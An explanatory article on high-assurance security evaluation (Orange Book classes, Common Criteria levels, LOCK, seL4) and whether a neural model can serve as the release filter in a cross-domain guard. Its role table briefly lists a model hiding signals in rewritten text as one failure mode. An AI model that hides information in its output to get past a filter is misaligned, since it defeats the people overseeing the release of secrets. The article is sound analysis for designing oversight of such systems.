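# High-assurance security evaluation and neural models that decide what may be released

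## What the strictest criteria demand of trusted code

High-assurance security evaluation is the independent examination of a computer product to establish, on strong evidence, that it enforces a stated security policy. Governments developed the practice to protect classified information on shared computers. Two sets of rules have shaped it: the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, and the Common Criteria, the international standard that evaluators use today. Both were written for conventional programs. To reach the highest levels, a developer must keep the code that protects secrets small and simple, describe its behaviour mathematically, and give evaluators all of the code.

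A neural network gives evaluators very little to read in that sense. It is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights from examples, without a programmer choosing any of them, and in general nobody can yet point to the ones that hold a given rule. Such models are still attractive for one security task in particular, the release decision, which determines whether information may pass from a more protected network or group to a less protected one. A conventional program can check a document's label and search for listed words, but it cannot tell, as a language model often can, that an unmarked paragraph about fuel deliveries gives away where a ship will be next week.

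The example used throughout is invented. An organisation runs a network that holds information classified Secret, the middle of the three US levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret). Its staff send 2,000 messages a day towards a less protected network. A guard, which is a device or program between the two networks, checks each message before it passes, and the organisation wants a neural model inside the guard to act as the filter. One in 50 messages must not go out, which is 40 a day, or 14,600 a year.

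A wrongful release occurs when the filter lets through something it should have blocked, and the filter's miss rate is the share of such items it lets through. At a miss rate of 1 in 100, the organisation would have 146 wrongful releases a year; at 1 in 10,000, it would have one or two. A filter that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero, but nobody would use it. One party must argue that this filter is fit to switch on and another must judge that argument, and both will start from criteria written without such a filter in mind.

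### The reference monitor

The central idea is older than the Orange Book. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, put forward the reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data and permits only the authorised ones. The Department of Defense later adopted Anderson's three conditions for any working version of it:

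- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, and for them to be sure that the analysis and the tests are complete.

In their 1976 summary, which appears in IEEE TCSP's *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula credited the panel behind Anderson's report with a second principle, that comprehensive and rigorous modelling is an intrinsic part of any solution. Most of the requirements at the top evaluation levels come from the third condition and this principle.

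For the example filter, ordinary engineering can meet the first two conditions, whatever is inside the model. The organisation can put the model on its own locked-down machine, make its files read-only, and wire the two networks so that every message between them must pass through the filter. The third condition depends on what is inside the model, so securing its surroundings cannot satisfy it.

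By 1985 the Department of Defense had loosened the wording of that condition slightly, reading "small enough" as a demand for sufficiently simple organisation and complexity, which emphasises structure more than size. It also wanted to evaluate commercial products whose protection mechanisms were too large or complicated to meet the condition fully, so it adopted a broader term, the trusted computing base (TCB), which covers all the hardware, firmware and software on whose correctness the security policy depends.

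A component can stay outside the TCB only if the policy would still hold when that component misbehaved. A word processor on the Secret network can be full of bugs, or even hostile, without any secret escaping, provided the TCB confines it. The example filter must be inside, because a wrong answer from it is itself a wrongful release. Decades ago, the Department of Defense listed a "front-end security filter" among the forms a TCB might take, and defined it as a process that applies a security policy to data before the data leave the system, which closely fits the example.

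According to the same passage, the more code the TCB contains, the harder it is to be confident that the TCB meets the reference monitor conditions under all circumstances.

### Why a program that lowers a classification must be trusted

A guard needs more trust than almost any other program on a classified network. The reason lies in the security model that Bell and LaPadula developed in the 1970s, which the Department of Defense used as its standard example of a formal policy model. The model gives every active program (a "subject") and every container of data (an "object") a security level, and applies two main rules:

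- A subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's.
- A subject may write to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's.

The second rule, the *-property (pronounced "star property"), forbids writing information to a lower security level. The rule is needed because a person cleared for Secret can presumably be trusted not to copy secrets into an unclassified file, but the software they run may not be. A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful while covertly abusing the permissions of whoever runs it. If an officer with a Secret clearance runs one, it can read everything the officer can read, but the *-property prevents it from writing any of that to a lower level. Researchers showed that the rule is enough to stop a Trojan horse from leaking information in this way, so an organisation that enforces it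 need not inspect its ordinary programs.

A guard violates the *-property by design, because it reads Secret messages and writes some of them to a lower network. Every workable system needs some exception of this kind. In a critique of the Bell-LaPadula model, McLean (1987) remarked that a model which never allowed an object's level to change would be too confining. Bell-LaPadula therefore exempts trusted subjects from the *-property. At the Orange Book's highest class, the two access rules hold for all subjects outside the TCB, so a program with permission to write down has to be inside it.

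The exemption comes with no replacement rule. Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem proves that a system which starts in a secure state and follows the rules stays secure, but it doesn't help distinguish a trusted subject's good releases from its bad ones. The Department of Defense required only that someone authorise any move of data to a lower level. An organisation needs evidence about the guard itself to support anything else it wants to believe about it.

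### The Orange Book's classes

The Department of Defense sorted products into four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top, and split the middle two into classes. Division D holds products that failed evaluation. A C1 system separates users from one another's data, assuming that they cooperate and work at the same level of sensitivity. C2 adds individual accountability through logins and audit records. B1 adds sensitivity labels and the mandatory rules on reading and writing. For B2, the developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, structure the TCB clearly and look for covert channels, which are mechanisms not meant for communication that can be used to pass information in violation of the policy. The next two classes, B3 and A1, are the ones that matter for a guard protecting real secrets.

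Up to about B1, confidence comes mostly from testing. Above that it comes increasingly from the way the developer designed and built the product.

At B3, the TCB must satisfy all three of Anderson's conditions. The developer must build it around a "complete, conceptually simple protection mechanism with precisely defined semantics", arrange it in layers, put significant engineering effort into reducing its complexity, and exclude any module that is not critical to protection. A team that thoroughly understands the implementation then tests the TCB, working from the design documents, source code and compiled code. To pass, the TCB must have no design flaws and no more than a few correctable implementation flaws found in testing, and there must be reasonable confidence that few remain.

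The builders of the example guard could partly do this by moving the message viewer, the statistics page and the administrator's search tool out of the TCB. But the complexity is in the model, which would stay. A language model that can recognise a ship's movements in a note about fuel has learned from a vast range of text, and its weights also encode abilities that are not critical to protection, such as cookery and verse forms. Nobody knows how to remove these abilities as one removes a module, because training did not store them in modules.

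Class A1, the highest, adds no security features to B3. It adds proof. The developer must produce a formal top-level specification, which is a mathematical description of what the TCB does at its interface, including its effects, exceptions and error messages. The Department of Defense set five criteria for verifying the design:

1. The developer documents a formal model of the security policy and proves mathematically that the model is consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the policy.
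2. The developer writes the formal top-level specification, with abstract definitions of the functions the TCB performs and of the hardware or firmware mechanisms that keep separate execution domains apart.
3. The developer shows that the specification is consistent with the model, by formal techniques where verification tools exist and by informal ones otherwise.
4. The developer shows informally that the implementation is consistent with the specification, by matching each element of the specification to elements of the TCB.
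5. The developer uses formal techniques to find and analyse covert channels, and justifies any that remain. (Informal techniques will do for channels that depend on timing.)

The five link the policy to a model of it, the model to the specification, and the specification to the working system. Each link is weaker than the one before. The first is a mathematical proof, and the second is a proof where the tools allow. The third is an argument, which the developer supports by mapping the formal specification to the TCB's source code, by hand or otherwise. So even at A1 nobody proves that the code is correct. The Department of Defense left that for a future class "beyond A1", and observed that formally verifying an operating system's security-relevant source code "has proven to be a difficult task".

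A neural filter breaks this chain in two places. The first is the specification. A developer can formally specify that the filter takes in a message and returns either "release" or "withhold", but can't formally specify that it returns "release" only if the message contains nothing that the policy protects, because no one has a mathematical definition of when a piece of English contains a given secret. The second is the mapping to source code. The program that runs a neural network repeats simple arithmetic, and it is the same program whether the weights make a careful filter or one that releases everything. An evaluator could therefore trace every line of it to a specification without learning anything about the release decision.

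A1 also requires strict version control, which neural models have better prospects of meeting because their weights are a file that is easy to fingerprint. The developer must control the specifications, source code, running code and test material for the product's whole life, protect the master copies, and ensure that each site receives exactly what left the factory. The developer must also have tools that compare a new version with the old one and confirm that only the intended changes were made. This is harder with neural models, because retraining may shift nearly all the weights slightly, and comparing them doesn't show which behaviour changed.

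### Why tests alone earn only a low class

In 1985 the Department of Defense decided that good test results were not enough to place an operating system in the higher classes. Its reasoning also counters the claim that nobody needs to read a neural filter's weights if the filter performs well in tests. When developers add security to a system late, the trusted computing base (TCB) spreads over much of the system, which then lacks the conceptual simplicity that analysis requires. Evaluators can judge such a system only from test results. But a computer system is too complicated for any set of tests to cover everything it might do, so an attacker may still break in after it has passed them all. Such systems must therefore go into the lower classes. Products that developers build around a TCB from the start can support formal analysis and structured testing, so they deserve more confidence.

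Almost every step carries over to the example filter. A general-purpose language model is a very clear case of a system to which developers add security afterwards, by further training or written instructions. It is also more complex than any operating system of the 1980s. The part of the argument about attackers applies most strongly. Suppose the filter withholds 9,990 of 10,000 test messages that it should withhold. That is good evidence about messages resembling the test set, but a person who wants to smuggle a secret out will look for wording that resembles the ten it released.

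The argument has two limits. First, a developer in 1985 could, at least in principle, replace a sprawling operating system with a small kernel that enforced the same access rules, but no small program can interpret the meaning of free text. The realistic alternatives to a neural filter are a word list, which is easy to analyse but misses a great deal, and a human reviewer, who gets tired and has not been formally verified either. Second, the Department of Defense still allowed some uses of systems whose assurance rested on tests. It tied the required assurance to the risk, measured by how sensitive the data were and how widely users' clearances varied, and reserved higher-risk settings for systems that people could analyse. By that standard, a filter between two networks of nearly equal sensitivity poses less risk than one between a Secret network and the public internet.

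### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria separate functional requirements, which cover what a product must do, from assurance requirements, which cover the evidence needed to show that it does. The Orange Book bundled the two in its classes. Under the Common Criteria, a developer can choose many functions with light evidence, or one function with very heavy evidence.

In *SoK*, Patel (2026) draws on experience as an evaluator at an accredited US laboratory to describe the evaluation process. The vendor sets out what it claims the product does in a document called the security target. The target of evaluation is the part of the product inside the evaluation boundary, in one exact version and configuration. The laboratory examines the target of evaluation only against the security target, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. The resulting certificate covers only that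 version and configuration, not the next software release, and it does not mean that the product is free of vulnerabilities.

What a certificate covers depends on where the vendor draws the evaluation boundary. Patel notes that a product can be certified even though nobody examined its most-used features, because they fell outside that boundary. A vendor may also assign a security function to the product's environment, in which case the evaluation assumes the function works instead of checking it. For example, a vendor could place the guard's network interfaces and audit log inside the boundary and simply assume that "the content analysis component correctly identifies messages that must be withheld". The certificate would be genuine but would contain no evidence about the release decision.

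The Common Criteria (2022) offer seven ready-made packages of assurance requirements, called evaluation assurance levels (EALs). In the table, "semi-formal" describes a notation that has restricted syntax and defined meaning but is not fully mathematical.

| Level | Official name | Main design evidence beyond the level below | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic functional specification and user guidance | Basic; evaluators look for weaknesses only in public sources, then test for them |
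| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design and security architecture | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Architectural design | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design; the implementation itself, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal specification and design; well-structured internals | Moderate |
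| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of the security policy; minimally complex internals; complete mapping of the implementation | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal specification; formal presentation of the high-level design | High |

The last two rows restate the Orange Book's B3 and A1. At EAL6 the developer has to supply a formal model of selected security policies, map the whole implementation to the design, and show that the internals are modular, layered and as simple as possible. EAL7 adds a formal specification to the semi-formal one, along with a formal presentation of the high-level design. The developer must also test down to the implementation level, and the evaluators confirm all of the developer's test results instead of a sample. In practice, the Common Criteria restrict EAL7 to products with tightly focused security functions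 suited to extensive formal analysis.

EAL4 is the highest level that a vendor is likely to reach economically with an existing product line, and a neural filter built on a general-purpose language model starts from an existing product. A vendor may add requirements to a level or replace one with a stricter version, but the Common Criteria do not recognise a claim to a level minus one of its components, such as "EAL6 except for the simple internals". A vendor whose filter lacks simple internals can therefore claim EAL5 at most, which requires only that they be well structured, and it is doubtful that a trained network meets even that requirement.

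The Common Criteria (2022) were the first major revision of the standard since 2017. They moved the assurance levels into a separate fifth part and introduced "exact conformance", under which an evaluation may not go beyond the scope of the product's claims. The current edition dates from May 2026. In its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists revised terminology, clearer rules on claims and corrected mistakes as the main changes. In the third part, which holds the assurance requirements, ISO/IEC (2026) list only new terminology and a missing developer step restored to the requirement for a formal policy model. Neither list includes a relaxation for machine learning.

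According to Patel, the US scheme has replaced the graded EALs with protection profiles, which are fixed sets of requirements for a whole category of product. Every firewall, for example, faces exactly the same profile, and certification against a profile determines what agencies may buy for national security systems. This makes products comparable but gives up graded depth. The vulnerability analysis under these profiles assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, which poorly describes a foreign intelligence service that wants the example network's messages.

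Profiles also depend on lists. A vendor claims certain encryption methods, versions and key sizes, and the evaluator tests each entry. Patel argues that no step of this procedure works for a machine-learning component, because its behaviour is a learned function, its version changes whenever the weights do, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance. Patel considers it an open question what a functional requirement for a classifier should assert. ISO/IEC caution more generally that applying the standard to inappropriate products, or with unsuitable methods, "can result in meaningless evaluation results".

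### Evaluation and permission to operate

A product that has passed evaluation still needs accreditation before anyone may use it. Accreditation is an official's decision to let a system operate in a given place at a stated risk. Department of Defense evaluators assessed a product without regard to where it would be used, and completing their evaluation did not amount to approval for any particular site. The approving official also had to consider the users, the sensitivity of the data, the physical security of the building and the working procedures, and remained ultimately responsible. ISO/IEC keep the same division in 2026, treating accreditation as a separate administrative process that covers a product in its full surroundings and uses evaluation results as one input.

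This means the example filter could still be approved, although the criteria alone would rule it out. An accrediting official may know that the receiving network belongs to a close ally, that a person reviews every message about operations before the filter sees it, or that the alternative is a backlog which staff get round by telephone. These facts do not make the model analysable, but they help the official judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The official can also attach conditions that no product evaluation could impose.

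### The demands set against a neural network

Developers can meet the demand for complete analysis for some neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method for certifying *safety nets*, which are neural networks used in aviation whose inputs are a limited set of discrete values. The developer tests the network exhaustively by running it on every permitted input, comparing each output with a formally defined right answer, and correcting all the discrepancies. The method requires a finite list of inputs and a known correct output for each, and free text has neither. Even if messages are limited to 100 words, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible sequences. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many for any computer to test.

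Formal verification of neural networks is similarly limited. Researchers can prove some properties of trained networks, such as bounds on how far the output moves when the input changes slightly. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes requirements on deep networks as notoriously difficult to check, and notes that the guarantees often depend on simplified assumptions or on procedures that take a great deal of computation. Such bounds also fall short of proving that a network releases no secrets.

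| Demand | Where it comes from | A network with billions of learned weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Anderson's third condition; B3; EAL6 | Nobody can separate the weights that the policy needs from the rest and discard the remainder | Fails outright |
| Completely analysable | Anderson's third condition; B3 | Free text has too many possible inputs to test, and the network has no simple structure from which to reason about them | Fails outright |
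| Precisely specified | B3; A1; EAL7 | Developers can specify the input format, the permitted outputs and the arithmetic, but not which messages contain a secret | Fails for the release decision; achievable for the interface |
| Formally verified | A1; EAL7 | Without a formal specification of the decision there is nothing to verify it against; proofs of narrower properties are possible | Fails for the release decision |
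| Controlled in its versions | B2 and above; every EAL in some degree | Developers can fix and fingerprint the weights, code and settings, though comparing two sets of weights does not reveal what changed in behaviour | Achievable |
| Resistant to penetration | B2 and above; every EAL, against stronger attackers at the higher levels | Testers can attack the filter and count their successes, but cannot show that few flaws remain | Testable; falls short of B3 on tests alone |

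## What formal evidence has cost and what it has bought

A neural filter cannot supply the formal evidence that the top levels require, so anyone who wants to use one must offer other evidence. How strong that evidence needs to be depends on what formal evidence achieved when developers produced it, which they seldom did. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* lists 76 Orange Book evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same product. Only 15 were at class B2 or above, and four of those were at A1.

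### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, a major computer maker of the period, tried to produce another A1 product. It wanted a kernel (the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware) that met every A1 requirement and still ran its customers' existing software. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) describes the result, a virtual-machine monitor, which is a program that makes one computer behave as several separate ones. Each virtual machine had its own security level and could run a complete copy of one of Digital's existing operating systems. An intruder who took over one of those copies would still be inside its virtual machine, so the operating systems could stay outside the TCB.

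This was also the cheaper design. A conventional secure kernel would have needed a layer imitating Digital's main operating system, and Karger and colleagues estimated that the layer would cost about as much to develop as the operating system. Digital would also have had to update the layer whenever the operating system changed, for a market that Karger and colleagues already called limited. The engineers kept the kernel simple by leaving out features that virtual-machine monitors usually offer, such as the ability to run the monitor inside one of its own virtual machines.

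On a typical day in 1990, about 40 engineers and managers were logged in to a machine running Digital's kernel, and the team did all of the kernel's development on it. Government evaluators were analysing the design for an A1 rating while the team worked on the formal specification and proofs. Digital cancelled the product that year because, according to Lipner, too few customers wanted it. IBM had also built a class B2 system, a version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers, but stopped selling it and gave it to a security consultancy. By then it was clear that commercial customers did not want mandatory security rules.

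### What LOCK's timesheets show

The best cost figures come from the Logical Coprocessing Kernel (LOCK), a US government project to build a general-purpose trusted computing base that met or exceeded A1. Honeywell won the contract in 1987, and the team later became a separate company, Secure Computing. Government contracts required audited timesheets, so an employee could later calculate the cost of each activity. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) puts the total for 1987 to 1992 at about $23 million. Software development took 211,391 hours, or roughly 117 person-years at 1,800 hours a year.

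The TCB came to 115,887 lines of code, of which fewer than 1,000 ran in the processor's most privileged mode. Formal work on it took 37,581 hours, about 21 person-years, and added 58% to the cost of the TCB software. Mathematicians wrote a formal security policy and a formal specification of the TCB's interface, totaling 13,219 lines, and proved that the two were consistent. They needed another 20,676 lines of intermediate results, or lemmas, to guide the proof software through the argument. The proofs covered only the design. An attempt to formally specify the lowest level of the code produced specifications too complex for the tools of the late 1980s.

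Smith then counted which activities had uncovered the flaws in LOCK's multilevel security, the mechanism that keeps data at different classifications apart.

| Activity | Share of multilevel security flaws found | Share of the hours spent on these activities |
|---|---|---|
| Writing system specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Writing the formal design specification | 25% | 27% |
| Matching specifications to code | 18% | 12% |
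| Proving the design consistent with the policy | 25% | 8% |
| Integration, testing and debugging | 11% | 34% |

The three formal activities (the second, third and fourth rows) found 68% of these flaws in 47% of the hours. The proofs appear especially efficient, but they can't be written without the specification, which took hours of its own. The comparison also makes formal methods look better than they are, because LOCK began as research and its managers put proof ahead of testing. The team never systematically tested every access between security levels. When the same company did so on a later product, it found numerous flaws in the same mechanisms.

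Roger Schell, who helped create the Orange Book, disputed the LOCK figures. Smith (2013) recounts in *TCSEC* that Schell had seen completely different numbers on other A1 projects and concluded that the LOCK team had not followed the A1 process correctly. Smith disagreed and noted that Schell had no documents to support his observation. LOCK is only one project, so its percentages are a poor guide to what another team would find.

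### The mail guard that bypassed its own proofs

In 1994 Secure Computing turned LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which passed email between Secret and unclassified networks and did nearly the same job as the example filter. The conversion cost about $9 million more over two years, and the company installed a couple of dozen LOCK systems in military command centres.

A guard has to break the rule against writing to a lower level, so the guard's application software bypassed LOCK's multilevel security. Smith concluded that this "rendered the formal analysis irrelevant". The proofs established that the system enforced the rules except where privileged software bypassed them, and bypassing them is a guard's main function. Smith's team later extended the formal policy to cover how the guard was supposed to behave, which made the proofs relevant again.

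The formal evidence covered the mail guard's machinery, but a person made the release decision. A user on the Secret side could send a message only after reviewing it by hand to verify that it was unclassified. A neural filter that took over this review should therefore be compared with a human reviewer, and its builders need not match a proof that the mail guard never had. They do need to match the evidence for everything else in the system.

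Smith also compared formal work with testing on the guard as a whole. Over 90 days, only 14% of all the flaws found were of a type that formal assurance could detect. The assurance team found 19% of the total, so some of its finds must have been of other kinds. LOCK's 68% is higher because it counts only flaws in multilevel security, the property that the mathematicians had modelled, while the guard figures include crashes, lost mail and anything else that went wrong. In the 2013 talk, Smith compared formal assurance to a dog trained to sniff out drugs, because it finds what it looks for.

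LOCK and the mail guard never completed an A1 evaluation. The company could not risk the expense, and Smith's colleagues had expected the government to pay, but it was not prepared to. Customers' accrediting officials approved the guard anyway, using the assurance documents and extensive third-party testing. This is a partial precedent for the example filter, because officials accepted good evidence in place of a certificate, but that evidence included a formal specification and proofs.

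### seL4: a proof that reaches the code

Early drafts of the Orange Book included a full class for proof of the source code, called "verified implementation". The published version left such proof to a future class beyond A1. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported a proof of this kind for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel, also called seL4, is small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, compared with LOCK's 115,887 lines.

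The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what actually runs. At each step the team proved *refinement*, which means that the more detailed version never does anything the less detailed one forbids. Suppose a relation R pairs each state *s* of the detailed version with a matching state *σ* of the abstract one. The team had to show that

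if R(*s*, *σ*) holds and the detailed version can move from *s* to *s′*, then the abstract version can move from *σ* to some *σ′* for which R(*s′*, *σ′*) holds.

If this is true of every possible move, the two versions will always correspond, whatever users do. Refinement is also transitive, so the C code refines the abstract specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, enters an infinite loop or mishandles a malicious request.

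In 2009 the proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and cache handling were correct. It also left out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the project has since extended the proof to the compiled binary on some processors, which reduces the reliance on the compiler. The page argues that a complete list of assumptions is valuable in itself, because a sceptic can examine a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code.

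Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. It is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a second kernel to take only six person-years. They compared these figures with an industry rule of thumb that EAL6 certification costs $10,000 per line of code. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $87 million and, in their view, provided far less assurance.

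LOCK's formal work had also taken about 20 person-years, but it produced proofs about the design of a large system, while the work on seL4 produced proofs about the code of a very small one. A developer who wants proof down to the code has to keep the code small, as Anderson's third condition requires.

Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had turned up before the proof began in earnest. The earlier step, between the two specifications, had led to some 500 changes, about half of them to fix bugs in the design or algorithms. Typical faults were missing checks on user input and side effects that disturbed other parts of the kernel. None of the errors in the C code was deep, because the programmers were working from a detailed, already verified design.

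Klein and colleagues also accepted an objection that a cynic might raise, that the proof shows only that the code has precisely the same bugs as the specification. They answered that the specification is a third of the size of the code and uses simpler concepts, which makes it easier to reason about, and that the proof eliminates whole classes of programming error. Both points depend on having a specification that is simpler than the program and that knowledgeable people can recognise as what they wanted.

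### What a certificate predicts

LOCK and seL4 show that formal work finds flaws during development. They don't show whether certified products have fewer flaws in use, and the largest study of that question found mixed results. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software matched the certified products by vendor, name and version to entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of known security flaws. When they checked a sample by hand, 89% of the matches were right.

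The study found at least one known vulnerability in products covered by 88 active certificates and 274 archived ones, about 7% of the total. Of these vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product was certified and 41% before. Those already public at certification are harder to excuse, since even EAL1 requires evaluators to search public sources for weaknesses.

The researchers then used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) to compare each product's EAL with its record. It ranges from −1 (products with higher levels always rank lower on the other measure) through 0 (no consistent trend) to +1 (products with higher levels always rank higher). The researchers also calculated ρ for some of the individual requirements that make up the levels.

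| Requirement | ρ with number of vulnerabilities | ρ with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Configuration management | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Products with higher EALs had about as many known vulnerabilities as the rest, but those vulnerabilities were somewhat less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship between EAL and severity strong, but a ρ of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings. Configuration management, the control of versions and changes, has the strongest association with milder flaws, and functional specification has the weakest of those listed. Configuration management is also the one traditional demand that a neural filter can meet. The difference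 between the two associations is small, though, and careful vendors may simply be better at everything.

The study provides very little information about formal evidence. Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of this analysis because that industry seldom reports its flaws to the public database. They had found only two distinct vulnerabilities in smartcards, affecting 23 certificates. Yet certificates at EAL4 and above are mostly for smartcards and their chips. In an earlier count of certificates, Smith found that most products were at EAL4 and a "depressingly small number" were higher. With so few products above EAL4, even a large benefit from formal methods would hardly show in the totals.

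A public database also records only the flaws that somebody has found and reported. Researchers examine a popular firewall far more closely than a guard with a few dozen copies sold to the military, and anyone who finds a flaw in the guard may have good reasons not to report it. A lack of reported flaws in an obscure product is therefore weak evidence of security, and this will apply to the example filter too.

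### Is certification theatre?

Some critics regard certification as a costly display of scrutiny that leaves products no safer. Ross Anderson (not the Anderson of the 1972 report) and Shailendra Fuloria argued in 2009 that laboratories have a reason to be lenient, because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that judges its product. Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Anderson returned to the subject in 2012. Janovsky and colleagues summarise their complaint as a lack of transparency, and say the problem persists.

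Considerable evidence supports the critics. According to a US government audit that Smith cites, an EAL4 evaluation cost between $150,000 and $350,000 and took nine to 25 months. Certified chips made by Infineon generated encryption keys so weak that attackers could work out the private ones. This flaw, called ROCA, became public in 2017 and affected Estonia's national identity cards. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to certificates of products with known vulnerabilities. One vendor took three years to fix flaws that had been public before the original certification. Several others argued that the flaw lay outside the evaluation boundary, and gave their reasons in a document that the public cannot see.

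Governments came to share some of these doubts. According to Lipner, it was clear by the late 1990s that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. The members of the Common Criteria eventually concluded that examining products and their extensive design documents in detail brought no benefit, and they moved towards narrow tests of specified features. In 2014 the US scheme said that broad evaluation of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

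Defenders of formal methods can reply that hardly any of these products had formal evidence. The Common Criteria require it only from EAL6 up, and Heiser (2021) notes in *Verification and seL4* that even at EAL7 the evidence about the implementation stays informal. Nobody proved anything about an EAL4 firewall, so a flaw in one is not an argument against proof.

The reply is sound, but it leaves the defenders with almost no field record. Schell claimed that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch. He and some veterans of the National Security Agency cited a computer there that had run for 20 years without one. Smith pointed out that nobody had shown that the computer stayed secure. The best evidence for formal methods is still the number of flaws found during projects such as LOCK and seL4. This shows that formal methods remove errors that testing misses, but not how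 many break-ins they prevented. Nobody has that figure, so it would be unfair to ask a neural filter's sponsors to beat it.

### When AI writes the proofs

Most of the effort on seL4 went into writing the proof, and this kind of work has become much faster. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that its agents took 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the agents found errors in it, most of them minor.

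Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a separate program checks every step. This was less reassuring in LOCK's day, because the team had doubts about whether its proof checker was sound and the proofs were too long to recheck by hand. But the proof software used for seL4 can export a proof to a small, simple, independent checker.

Unlike a theorem, a program can be changed to make the proof easier. The seL4 team rearranged the kernel during the proof, in discussion with its designers, and about half of the 500 changes in the first step were made to simplify the proof. AI agents would need the same freedom. If they had it, there is no obvious reason they could not do most of the work, and proofs that once took 20 person-years may become affordable on an ordinary product budget. For the example filter, the natural properties to prove are those of the guard's conventional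 parts: that no message bypasses the model, that what leaves is exactly what the model read, and that a "withhold" answer always stops the message.

The release decision is different because a filter that reads free text does not yet have a formal specification to be proved against. The seL4 team wrote its abstract specification in about four person-months, a sixtieth of the time that the proof took. AI can reduce the work of proof, but the filter needs a specification before that work can begin.

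Suppose the organisation asks an AI system to prove that its filter never releases a message labelled Secret. With a simple label check in front of the model, the proof would be correct and easy to produce, but it would not cover an unmarked paragraph on fuel deliveries that gives away a ship's position. The AI could also write a fuller specification, but somebody would then have to decide whether it captures the policy. The proof cannot settle this because it takes the specification as given. Secure Computing's mathematicians had the same trouble with the first mail guard, where the proofs were valid but the policy exempted the software that mattered. As proofs become easier to produce, vendors will be able to present many more of them, and evaluators will do better to check what each one proves than to judge it by its length.

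## Choosing how much of the release decision the model holds

How much evidence an evaluator needs about a neural filter depends on how much power its builders give it. The evaluator can largely ignore what happens inside the model if its mistakes cannot release anything, but every weakness matters if the model writes the outgoing text itself. The builders should therefore decide the model's role before choosing the model. Five roles are plausible for the example filter, and each puts something different into the trusted computing base (TCB).

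| Role | What the model may do | What the TCB includes | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold-only | Stop a message that a conventional guard would release | The conventional guard and the code that combines the two answers | Secrets that both the guard and the model miss; harmless messages stopped |
| Adviser | Recommend a decision to a person, who releases | The person, and the software that displays the message and records the decision | The person follows bad advice or stops reading |
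| Proposer | Submit a message with a justification, which a small verified program checks | The checker, its rules and the records it consults | Rules that permit too much; errors in the records |
| Fixed-format releaser | Release alone, but only messages in a fixed format | The model and the program that enforces the format | Secrets in permitted fields |
| Rewriter | Edit free text and release it alone | The model and everything that runs it | Secrets left in or paraphrased; signals hidden in the wording |

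### What a verified filter looks like

Most of these roles rely on conventional code next to the model, and researchers were proving such code correct in the early 1980s. A team at the University of Texas built the Message Flow Modulator, a program much like the example guard, to monitor sensitive traffic from the US Navy's Ocean Surveillance Information System. *Mechanical Proofs about Computer Programs* (Good, 1984) explains that the program searches every message for a list of patterns, each a sequence of letters and digits, even where spaces or punctuation break a pattern up. If it finds one, it sends the message to an audit log with a description of the pattern. Otherwise it forwards the message with a very minor modification.

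The specification has the form

*y* = *f*(*x*, *r*) and *z* = *g*(*x*, *r*),

where *x* is the stream of incoming characters, *r* the list of patterns, *y* what goes to the destination and *z* what goes to the log. This is a strong specification, because it fixes both outputs exactly for every possible input, including badly formed messages. The team wrote the program and its specification in Gypsy, a language designed for proof, and proved that the program met the specification. The program had 556 lines and the specification 1,283, and the whole job took 13 working months. An outside group then tested the modulator in a live setting, and it passed every test at the first attempt. According to *Gypsy and the GVE* (1999), nobody ever deployed it.

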